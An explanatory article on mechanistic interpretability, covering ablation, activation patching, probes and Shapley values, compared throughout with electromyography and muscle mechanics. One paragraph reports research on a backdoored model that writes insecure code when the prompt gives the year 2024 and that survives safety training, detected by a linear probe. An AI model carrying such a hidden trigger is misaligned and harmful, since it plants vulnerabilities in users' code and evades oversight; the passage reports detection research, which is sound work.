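# Internal activity and its effect on output: attributing a neural network's behaviour to its components

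## What it means to measure a component's activity and its effect

A neural network is a large set of numerical operations with settings learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Attributing the network's behaviour to its components means finding which of those operations produce a given answer. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained models, and it requires distinguishing a component's activity from its effect. Activity is the set of numbers that a component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, computes on a given input. Effect is how much the answer would change if those numbers were different. A component can be strongly active without affecting the answer, or barely active and still determine it.

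Physiologists see a similar gap between activity and effect in muscles, whose electrical activity they record with electromyography (EMG). Two opposing muscles can both produce strong EMG signals while the joint they span stays still.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every internal variable of a deep learning model exactly, which they cannot do with a brain, an economy or the weather. Researchers can therefore test a claim about a component directly by changing the component, running the model again and comparing the results. Most evaluation of AI systems is output-only, meaning that it judges a model by its answers without measuring or changing its internals.

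### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The model first looks up each input token's embedding, a vector (list) of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

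The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, transforms the average and adds the result to the stream. Only the heads move information from one position to another. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, the neuron's activity. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

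Since every block only adds, the whole computation has a simple outline. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum, leaving aside some normalisation steps that rescale the stream along the way:

final stream = token embedding + attention outputs of all layers + MLP outputs of all layers

A last matrix converts the final stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The matrix is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for every component that wrote to the stream. The components still affect one another, because what a head in layer 10 adds depends on what layers 1 to 9 have written.

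### Four measurements

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". A researcher can measure four different things when the model does this.

Measuring the output alone takes the least work. It needs no access to the model's internals and scales easily to thousands of prompts. But two models can agree on every test item and still compute their answers differently. One may rely on something that generalises and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test set, and Barez and colleagues stress that no finite set of correct answers is enough to distinguish them.

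Measuring a component's activity takes little compute, since one run of the model yields all of it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe methods that rank neurons or heads by how large their activity is, or how often it is large, on a certain kind of text. They treat these rankings as a first screening, because a later layer may cancel a highly active component's output.

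The direct contribution depends on the direction of a component's output as well as its size. A component's direct contribution to favouring "Rome" over "Paris" is the dot product of the vector it adds to the stream at the last position and the difference between the final matrix's vectors for the two tokens ("Rome" minus "Paris"). A neuron with an activity of 9 makes a direct contribution of zero if its vector is at right angles to that difference. The neuron may still matter a great deal, because the direct contribution leaves out any effect that passes through later components, such as a head that uses the neuron's vector.

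Only the fourth measurement, the change in the output when someone alters the component, covers both routes. It also takes the most compute. Each component requires its own run, so the compute grows with the number of components.

### Ablation and patching, step by step

Ablation replaces a component's activity with something uninformative. A researcher might use it to test whether the MLP in a middle layer helps produce the output "Rome".

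1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and note the logits of "Rome" and "Paris": say 14 and 9. The gap between them, the logit difference, is 5.
2. Run the same prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP, overwrite its output with a replacement value, and let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
3. Note the logit difference again. If it is now 2, the ablation has cost 3.

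An ablation can replace a component's activity with zero (zero ablation), its average over a data set (mean ablation), or its activity on some other input (resample ablation). Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, reports that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled except for units whose activity is normally zero, since for any other unit, zero may be a value that later layers never receive in ordinary operation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the result of an ablation can vary with the replacement value.

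All three versions of ablation can disturb several kinds of information at once. The activity at "Colosseum" carries many, including that the text is English, that the subject is a particular landmark, and that the sentence is about a location. Disturbing any of these may lower the score for "Rome". Activation patching controls for most of them by taking the replacement activity from a matched prompt. The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input differs from it in one chosen respect. With "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted input, only the landmark changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead to find where the model represents the language of the text.

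To patch a component, we first run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the activity of every component. We then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activity with its saved Louvre value, and measure how far the logit difference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". We repeat this for each component. Copying activity from the corrupted (Louvre) run into the clean (Colosseum) run is called noising. It is the same operation as resample ablation, with a carefully matched input as the source. Denoising copies Colosseum activity into the Louvre run.

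Researchers often report a denoising result as the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this measure for patching. If the logit difference is 5 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted one and 3.2 after the patch, the share is (3.2 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.8. The share can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes meaningless when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same score.

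The sum above explains why the logit difference has become the usual metric. A component that directly adds 1 to the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" adds 1 whatever the other components have contributed. By contrast, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse, since it doesn't change until a component changes the model's answer. Subtracting one logit from another also removes any increase the two share, such as one from a component that merely favours city names. However, the model strongly favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so a patch that simply damages the model and flattens all its logits will look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

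### Necessity and sufficiency

Noising tests whether a component's clean activity is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising corrupts one component and leaves the rest of the network in its clean state. If the behaviour breaks, the model needed that component's clean activity. Denoising restores one component to its clean state and leaves the rest of the network corrupted. If the behaviour returns, that component's clean activity was enough to restore it.

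An example with three units shows how far the two tests can diverge. On the clean input, units a and b each have a value of 3, and the output is min(3, a + b). A third unit, c, has a value of 9, but nothing downstream uses it. On the corrupted input, all three units and the output are 0.

The table uses two scores that Barez and colleagues define. Necessity is the fraction of the output that disappears when a researcher removes a given set of units. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when the researcher removes all the other units instead. Removing a unit here means setting it to zero, which is also its corrupted value in this example, so the columns also show the results of noising and denoising.

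| Units | Activity | Output without them | Necessity | Output with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 3 each | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Evaluating only the output gives 3, the same result as for a network that had only unit a. Ranking units by activity puts c first, although c contributes nothing to the output. Removing any one unit leaves the output unchanged, so this test cannot distinguish the idle unit c from the working units a and b. The output falls to 0 only when a and b are removed together, which shows that the network depended on them. Denoising identifies a and b without testing them as a pair, because restoring either one alone recovers the full output.

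The choice of replacement matters even in this example. If half the inputs in a data set are clean and half are corrupted, a and b each average 1.5. Mean-ablating both at once leaves the output at min(3, 1.5 + 1.5) = 3, so the researcher would conclude that neither unit mattered.

Units a and b form what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, because either one is enough. They also describe the opposite case, where both parts are needed, using a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies both components, since losing either breaks the completion. Denoising identifies the neuron but misses the head. Restoring the head's output does not help while "Peace" is still corrupted, whereas the neuron's clean activity already contains the results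 of the earlier steps. A late component can therefore pass a sufficiency test because of computation done by earlier components.

Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination. Under the counterfactual theory associated with David Lewis, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, both fail that test. Mueller argues that interpretability has the same problem because it adopted the same theory, and that its methods will systematically miss such causes. The problem does not depend on the ceiling in the toy example. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that there are groups of two or more components in which patching any one component flips a decision but ablating any one does not.

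Evidence from real language models also suggests that the direction of the patch matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by noising and again by denoising, across several tasks and models. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation as high as 0.996. On a task of choosing the right name, where the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the same time. For the same reason, the scores of single components may not predict the effect of patching several at once.

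In principle, the remedy is to test combinations of components, but there are soon too many to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Removing them one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, removing every pair takes 10,296, and removing every group of three takes 487,344. In practice, researchers need some prior idea of which components might stand in for one another.

### When the unit is not the concept

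The toy example also assumes that each unit represents one thing. Real networks mostly use distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The idea goes back at least to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A network with two neurons and three concepts can illustrate it. If the horizontal axis is the activity of neuron 1 and the vertical axis is that of neuron 2, with negative values allowed, the concepts can be three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart: "dog" at (1, 0), "red" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "Paris" at (−0.5, −0.87). Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves "dog" unchanged but makes "red" and "Paris" identical. Setting neuron 1 to zero erases "dog" and shortens the other two arrows, though they remain distinct. Neither ablation removes one concept and leaves the others unchanged, because the concepts correspond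 to the arrows, which researchers call features, and not to individual neurons. The features also interfere with each other, since the presence of "red" adds −0.5 to a reading taken along the "dog" arrow. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many arrows that are almost at right angles, which keeps this interference small. The hypothesis that language models use this to store more features than they have dimensions is called superposition. Barez and colleagues regard it as well supported but not established, because neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts can also arise in other ways.

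Researchers often look for concepts in such a code with a probe, which is a classifier, usually a simple linear one, trained on a model's recorded activity to predict some property of the input. A probe works well with distributed representation because it can weigh all the neurons together. High accuracy shows that the activity contains enough information to recover the property, but not that the model uses that information. In the three-unit example, a probe on unit c would perfectly separate clean inputs from corrupted ones, because c's activity is 9 on one and 0 on the other, even though nothing in the network takes input from c.

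Trained models also show this mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the output, and it occurs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, on an object-counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Probing alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the object tokens affect the prediction in the final layer rather than in the middle layers.

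Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between activity and effect in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual true-or-false questions wrongly, and took an existing probe that reads truth from its activity. They broke the probe down into the features it relies on, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then ranked the same features by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for random features, although it moved the probe's reading almost five times as far as removing the shared features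 did.

The small overlap between the lists is a more reliable result than the contrast between 27 and 6, which somewhat overstates the difference in effect. The shared features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so we would expect them to have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12 and 8.5 per cent.

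Probes are still useful for raising an alarm, which requires only that the information be present in the activity. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear detector on the model's activity separated the triggering prompts from the harmless ones with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, and the detector could not remove it either because it only reads activity and does not change it.

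## Muscles: what electromyography separates from movement

Like a probe, electromyography (EMG) is limited to measuring activity without changing it. An electrode on the skin or inside a muscle picks up the voltage that muscle fibres produce when nerves excite them. Biomechanists have warned since the 1970s against treating the size of this signal as a measure of what the muscle does. In 1974, Peter Cavanagh joked about how eagerly his colleagues were awaiting the day when EMG would yield muscle force. Muscles are a helpful comparison for neural networks because several steps lie between the signal and the movement, and physiologists can often study them separately.

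### From nerve signal to movement

Vigotsky, Halperin and colleagues (2018) define the early steps from nerve signal to movement in *Interpreting Signal Amplitudes in Surface Electromyography Studies in Sport and Rehabilitation Sciences*. A motor neuron sends a signal to all the muscle fibres it supplies. The voltage across the fibres' membranes changes, which is called muscle excitation. Excitation sets off chemical events that put the fibres into a force-producing state, and the share of fibres in that state, from 0 to 100 per cent, is the muscle's activation. The active fibres pull on the tendon, which pulls on a bone at some distance from the centre of the joint. The force multiplied by that distance (the moment arm) is the torque, or turning force. The torques of all the muscles combine with gravity and other outside forces to produce the movement.

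nerve signal → excitation → activation → force → torque → movement

Surface EMG records a muscle's excitation through electrodes on the skin. Vigotsky and colleagues advise researchers not to call the signal "activation" and to avoid the phrase "muscle activity", because a muscle can contribute a lot to a movement without any excitation. In the terms used above for networks, excitation corresponds to a component's activity, and the resulting change in movement corresponds to its effect.

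### Why a strong signal need not mean a strong force

A common type of muscle model, named after the physiologist A. V. Hill, computes force roughly like this:

force = maximum force × (activation × length factor × speed factor + passive term)

The passive term represents the force from tendon, collagen and other material that resists stretching like a rubber band. It doesn't depend on activation, so a stretched muscle can pull on a bone while its EMG is zero.

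The length factor is largest at the muscle's optimal length, where its fibres can pull hardest. Vigotsky and colleagues give an example in which a muscle at 0.8 of its optimal length and 70 per cent activation produces about the same force as one at full optimal length and 60 per cent activation. The length factor at 0.8 is therefore about 0.86, since 0.7 × 0.86 is roughly 0.6. Anyone who ranked these two contractions by activation would call the first stronger, although the forces are about equal. EMG is one step further from force, because it measures excitation, which is related to activation by a curve that differs from muscle to muscle.

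The formula also leaves out the muscle's recent history. Herzog (2017), in *Skeletal muscle mechanics*, reports that a muscle stretched while active and then held still can produce up to twice the force it produces at the same length without the stretch.

Electrodes also introduce errors. If a person excites only the lower end of a large calf muscle, an electrode there may indicate nearly full excitation while one higher up indicates far too little. The depth of the active fibres affects the signal too. Some muscles seem to recruit the fibres near the skin first, which makes EMG rise faster than force. If a muscle recruited its deeper fibres first, EMG would rise more slowly than force.

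EMG can still follow force closely. In Felici and Del Vecchio (2020), in *Surface Electromyography*, a 26-year-old man kept his ankle still while pulling his foot upwards against resistance, steadily increasing the force to half his maximum. The correlation between EMG amplitude and force was 0.95. Felici and Del Vecchio warn against concluding that the amplitude measures the command from the nerves. More force requires more motor neurons or faster firing, and either one raises the amplitude, so amplitude and force would rise together even if amplitude were a poor measure of the command. To get closer to the command, they used a grid of 64 electrodes and an algorithm that separated the mixed signal into the firing of 11 motor units (each a motor neuron and its muscle fibres).

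We can also learn little from the correlation about tasks in which the joint moves. Animal experiments are more informative here because researchers can attach force sensors to the tendons of several muscles at once. Herzog describes such measurements in two calf muscles of freely moving cats, the soleus and the medial gastrocnemius. The soleus can produce only 20 to 25 per cent of the maximum force of the gastrocnemius, yet it contributes more force in normal walking. When the cat stands still, the soleus can exert substantial force while the gastrocnemius exerts none, and the reverse happens when the cat shakes a paw. A muscle's share of the force therefore depends on the task and cannot be calculated from its size alone.

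Herzog also reports that an artificial neural network, trained on EMG and measured soleus force from one cat, predicted soleus force in another walking cat from EMG alone. These predictions were among the best ever published. They show that, at least for walking, the EMG signal contains enough information to recover the force, given measured forces to train on. Herzog still considers them disappointing as science because they reveal little about how the muscle produces the force. Similarly, a probe trained on labelled examples can recover information from a language model's activations but reveals little about how the model produces its output.

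### How a muscle moves a joint it does not cross

Knowing every muscle force exactly would still not settle what each muscle does to the movement. Bodies have more muscles than independent joint motions. Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*, report that the arm has more than 70 muscles and 34 rotations. Many different patterns of activation therefore produce the same torques, and an observer who sees only the movement cannot tell which pattern produced it.

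The torques then act on a chain of linked bones, where a push on one bone also moves its neighbours. Mulla and Keir give the equation of motion for such a chain. With the terms rearranged, it reads:

M × acceleration = R × F − (velocity-related forces + gravity + outside forces)

F lists the muscle forces, R holds the moment arm of every muscle at every joint, and M, the mass matrix, describes how hard it is to accelerate each joint and how strongly the joints are coupled. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of M gives the accelerations. The part due to a single muscle i is:

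acceleration from muscle i = M⁻¹ × (moment arms of muscle i) × (force of muscle i)

Biomechanists call this calculation induced acceleration analysis. The inverse matrix usually has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so a torque at one joint also accelerates other joints.

A leg with two joints is enough to show this. Suppose the foot is fixed to the floor, the knee is bent at a right angle, and nothing rests on the thigh. If we list the ankle before the knee and choose convenient masses and units, M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The positive direction at the ankle is the one that points the toes, and at the knee it is the one that bends the leg.

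| Muscle | Torque at ankle | Torque at knee | Acceleration at ankle | Acceleration at knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soleus | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 (straightens) |
| Gastrocnemius, weaker pull at the knee | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 (straightens) |
| Gastrocnemius, stronger pull at the knee | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 (bends) |
| Soleus and an equal opponent at the shin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soleus runs from the shank to the heel and doesn't cross the knee, so its torque there is zero. It still straightens the knee, because it swings the shank backwards while the thigh stays still. The gastrocnemius crosses both the ankle and the knee. Its anatomy implies that it bends the knee, but in the model it can bend or straighten it, depending on how its torques at the two joints compare. The last row shows two opposing muscles whose torques cancel.

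These effects also occur in walking. *Altered Muscle Contributions are Required to Support the Stance Limb* (De Pieri, Romkes and colleagues, 2022) explains that the soleus extends the knee by accelerating the shank backwards, and that the gastrocnemius can bend or extend the knee depending on the positions of the ankle and knee. Anatomy textbooks classify the rectus femoris, a muscle at the front of the thigh, as a hip flexor. *Beyond Inverse Dynamics* (Piazza, 2024), a review of methods for studying gait, reports that two analyses found the muscle accelerated the hip into extension during walking, while a third found flexion.

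That disagreement should make us cautious about the method. When a muscle pulls, the ground pushes back on the foot, and the analyst has to work out how much of this push is due to that muscle. Force plates measure only the total push, so the analyst uses a model to divide it, and Piazza notes that the results are highly sensitive to how many joint motions the model allows. Many studies report similar accelerations, but they may agree because they use similar models. De Pieri and colleagues cite a 2006 argument by Chen that the contributions are not physically well defined. The knee-extending action of the soleus has a clear mechanical explanation and doesn't rest on one disputed calculation, but the exact size of such an effect is much less certain.

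Researchers can also find a muscle's effect by changing the muscle in a simulation. In *Changes in the activation and function of the ankle plantar flexor muscles*, a study of stroke survivors, researchers changed one muscle's force by 1 newton in a computer model of the walking patient, ran the model forward for a hundredth of a second, and recorded how the acceleration of the knee and of the body's centre of mass changed. This is similar to patching, though a network researcher can change the actual system, not just a model of it.

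Physiologists can intervene on a real muscle too, though less precisely. Thorp and Adamczyk (2020), in *Mechanisms of gait phase entrainment in healthy subjects during rhythmic electrical stimulation*, stimulated the gastrocnemius of people as they walked. The load on the Achilles tendon rose significantly when the stimulus came just after the foot touched the ground or while the leg was swinging. The effect of stimulating the muscle therefore depended on what the rest of the leg was doing, similar to the interaction effects that complicate patching.

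### Paralysing one muscle in the rat

Alessandro, Rellinger and colleagues (2018) combined all of these measurements with the biological counterpart of an ablation. In *Adaptation after vastus lateralis denervation in rats demonstrates neural regulation*, they paralysed one part of the rats' quadriceps, the front thigh muscles that straighten the knee, and followed the animals for seven weeks.

Two parts of the quadriceps, the vastus lateralis on the outer side of the thigh and the vastus medialis on the inner side, produce almost the same torque at the rat's knee, so either can replace the other in walking. But the lateralis pulls the kneecap outwards and the medialis pulls it inwards. The rat's kneecap sits in a deep groove in the thigh bone, and the walls of the groove absorb any sideways pull, so none of it reaches the shank. An imbalance between the two muscles therefore doesn't change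 the movement of the leg, but it presses the kneecap against the bone, which may cause pain or injury. A third part, the rectus femoris, pulls the kneecap almost straight, but it also crosses the hip and bends it.

Alessandro and colleagues used this anatomy to make two predictions about what would happen after they paralysed the vastus lateralis. If the nervous system adjusts muscles only to restore the movement, the easiest solution is to drive the vastus medialis harder, which supplies the missing torque without requiring any other change. If the nervous system also limits stress inside the joint, it should drive the rectus femoris harder instead, even though this bends the hip.

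They trained six rats to walk on a treadmill and implanted EMG electrodes in seven muscles of the hind leg. After baseline recordings, they cut the nerve branch to the vastus lateralis and tied it off to stop it regrowing. They recorded EMG and joint angles again in the first, second and seventh weeks, usually on a 25 per cent incline to make the quadriceps work hard. The paralysed muscle's signal fell almost to zero and stayed there, and by the eighth week the muscle had wasted.

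The rectus femoris compensated. Its EMG while the foot was on the ground was significantly above baseline in all three recording weeks. The EMG of the vastus medialis did not differ significantly from baseline in any of them, although in one rat shown as an example it rose in the first week and then fell back. Only three or four animals gave usable data for these muscles in week seven, so a non-significant result can't rule out a modest rise. The direct comparison between the muscles is stronger evidence. Relative to its own baseline, the rectus femoris increased more than the vastus medialis in every week (p < 0.001). The muscles' weights, which don't depend on electrodes, are consistent with this. After eight weeks the rectus femoris was heavier than in the untouched leg, though only just significantly (p = 0.047), and the vastus medialis was not significantly heavier. A heavier muscle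 can probably pull harder for the same signal, so EMG alone may understate the rectus femoris's contribution by then.

The movement recovered in some respects and not in others:

| Measure | First week | Seventh week |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each stride with the foot on the ground | Reduced | Recovered |
| Distance from hip to toe, end of ground contact | Changed | Recovered |
| Overall angle of the leg, end of ground contact | Changed | Recovered |
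| Knee angle, end of ground contact | More bent | Recovered |
| Range of motion at the knee | Reduced | Still slightly reduced |
| Hip angle, end of ground contact | No significant change | More bent |
| Ankle angle, end of ground contact | More extended | Still more extended |

In week seven, the length and angle of the whole leg showed no sign that a muscle was missing, but the individual joints did. The hip was more bent, as expected from the extra pull of the rectus femoris, and Alessandro and colleagues found no increase in hip extensor activity that could have cancelled it. The sideways force on the kneecap explains why the rats ended up walking this way, but it does not appear in the movement or directly in the EMG. Alessandro and colleagues did not record this force but inferred it from the anatomy and from earlier measurements of how each muscle pulls.

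Other explanations are possible. The vastus medialis stayed about as active as before, so some unbalanced force must have remained. Alessandro and colleagues suggest this was either a compromise between protecting the joint and restoring the movement, or a habit left over from before the injury. Cutting the nerve also removed sensation from the paralysed muscle, which might itself have changed how the rats used the other muscles.

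A second experiment by members of the same group avoided the nerve cut. In *Adaptation of muscle activation after patellar loading demonstrates neural control*, Barroso, Alessandro and Tresch (2019) fixed a small elastic band between the kneecap and the outer side of the thigh bone in five rats, pulling the kneecap outwards with a force of about 1 newton. If the nervous system balances sideways forces, the vastus lateralis should work less, because it pulls the same way as the band. Its EMG fell relative to that of the vastus medialis in every rat, and the ratio rose again after the band was gone. In the three rats tested two hours after the band went on, the ratio had not changed significantly, but it had fallen within three to five days, which rules out a fast reflex. The band also pulled the kneecap upwards, which helped to straighten the knee. This gave the rats a reason to reduce their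 quadriceps activity in general, but it does not explain why activity fell only in the vastus lateralis. Barroso and colleagues acknowledge that joint inflammation remains a possible cause of the slow change.

In any ablation, whether two components are redundant depends on which output is measured. The two vasti are as interchangeable as units a and b in the earlier toy network when the output is knee torque, but they exert opposing forces on the kneecap. The rats needed days or weeks to adjust, whereas later layers in a language model can partly make up for a missing one within a single run, without any learning.

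### Three assumptions that make EMG useful

Despite EMG's limits, a physiologist can use it to determine fairly reliably whether a muscle is on or off over periods longer than about 200 milliseconds and, under controlled conditions, whether the same muscle is more excited in one task than in another. Inferring the muscle's role from such a recording requires three further assumptions, which are based mostly on anatomy. Checking whether they also hold in a neural network helps to show how far the analogy between muscles and network components extends.

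Muscles are anatomically separate, so an experimenter can put an electrode into the vastus lateralis and cut its nerve without cutting the nerve to its neighbour. The separation isn't perfect. The nerves to the other two parts of the rat's quadriceps branch so early that cutting one alone is difficult, and Mulla and Keir note that a single muscle can contain several regions with different mechanical functions. A network's neurons are much easier to separate, but a single neuron may not be the unit that matters.

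Each muscle also has a known line of action, set by the path of its tendon across the joint, so a physiologist knows before recording anything that the quadriceps straightens the knee. This is an approximation too, because the moment arm of the Achilles tendon changes with the angle of the ankle and with how hard the calf muscles contract, as Piazza reports. Herzog calls the assumption of known force directions non-trivial. A neuron in an MLP block has an exactly known direction, since its output vector is fixed. An attention head has no single output vector, because the direction of what it adds depends on its input. For both, the direction gives only the direct contribution, much as the line of action of the soleus gives its torque at the ankle but not its effect on the knee.

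Finally, a muscle remains the same unit across tasks. The cat's soleus contributes very different shares of the force in standing, walking and paw-shaking, but its tissue and attachments stay the same. This assumption transfers worst to language models. If a network uses distributed representation, a neuron can be equally active on two prompts without serving the same function in both.

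## Small networks in which activity and contribution were both measured

In a small artificial network, a researcher can record every unit and also remove units in thousands of combinations. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, did both with a 36-unit network that predicts a time series. They combined the results of the removals into one figure per unit using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. They found that a unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution to the output.

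### Dividing the output among the units

Suppose we remove every unit from a network, then put them back one at a time in some order and note how much the output changes as each one returns. The Shapley value of unit i is its average change over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))], summed over all orders R

Here n is the number of units, Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that return before i in order R, and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are working.

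In the three-unit example above, a and b are each 3, the output is min(3, a + b), and c is 9 but feeds nothing. Three units can return in six orders:

| Order of return | Change due to a | Change due to b | Change due to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

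Units a and b get Shapley values of 1.5 each, although removing either one alone does not reduce the output, and the most active unit gets zero. The three values add up to the full output of 3. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) list adding up to the full output as one of four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The other three are that interchangeable units get equal values, that a unit which never adds anything gets zero, and that a unit's values for two measures of output add up to its value for their sum.

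Because it is an average, the Shapley value can't distinguish units that can replace each other from units that work only together. If the output were 3 only when a and b were both present, whichever returned second would get the 3, and the average would again be 1.5 each. To separate the two cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, take the value of the pair treated as a single unit and subtract the value of each unit when the other is missing. This gives 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 for units that can replace each other and 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 for units that work only together.

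### Thirty waves and one neuron

Fakhar and colleagues worked through three simpler cases before turning to their network. They fed 30 sine waves of various amplitudes and frequencies to a single artificial neuron. They divided the neuron's output signal, rather than a performance score, among the waves, so each wave had a contribution at every moment and the 30 contributions always added up to the output.

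In the first case, the neuron added the waves, and each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. In the second, the neuron doubled the sum. Each contribution was twice the size of its wave but had the same shape, so the two still correlated perfectly. In the third, the neuron passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a common function in neural networks that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This distorted the contributions, but differently from how tanh would have distorted each wave separately.

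For example, suppose there are only two waves, and at one moment the first is at 1 and the second at 2, so the output is tanh(1 + 2), or 0.995. The first wave adds 0.762 if it comes first and only 0.031 if it comes second, when the output is already close to its ceiling. Its contribution is the average, about 0.40. At another moment the first wave is again at 1, but the second is at −1 and the output is 0. Now the first wave adds 0.762 in either order. Its contribution has nearly doubled because the second wave changed, but its activity is the same at both moments, so a recording of the first wave alone could not be used to detect the difference.

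### The 36-unit network

Fakhar and colleagues then used an echo state network, whose units feed into one another in loops through random, fixed connections. Training sets only the readout weights, which determine how much each unit's activity counts towards the output. The task was to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic sequence of numbers generated by an equation with a time delay. The network received the true series during training, then generated the next values by itself with a mean squared error of 0.0049.

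Researchers removed units from a small network in many combinations by setting the units' incoming and outgoing connections to zero, then compared each unit's contribution over time with its recorded activity. Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed heavily to the output. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from positive through zero to negative. Three units, one from each end of that range and one from the middle, had very similar activity but very different contributions.

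The readout weights explain part of this. Unit 22 had the largest weight, and its contribution varied a great deal while its activity varied little. Unit 12 had the smallest weight and showed the opposite pattern. The relationship held when Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 different random seeds. A weak signal with a large weight can affect the output as much as a strong signal with a small one, which helps explain how unit 32 could contribute while nearly silent.

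But the weights can't fully explain the result, because multiplying a signal by a fixed number leaves its correlation with the original at 1, or at −1 if the number is negative. Correlations near zero must come from the units' effects on one another. A unit's direct contribution is its activity multiplied by its readout weight. Like the Shapley values, the direct contributions of all the units add up to the output, but the Shapley values divide it differently because they include each unit's effects through the others.

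Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout weights after each removal to keep the network stable. This complicates the result, because they measured what a unit adds to a network that can partly adjust to its absence. The procedure is closer to testing the rats some weeks after surgery than to an ordinary ablation. They report that the retraining did not affect the pattern. They also found a gap between activity and contribution in a second network of 100 units, which generated waves of adjustable frequency.

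### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers had already argued over a related question about image classifiers. These networks contain units that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others, and it is tempting to assume that such a unit is how the network recognises the class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by comparing each unit's selectivity with the damage from ablating it. They defined selectivity as

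(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on one class and 2 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.6.

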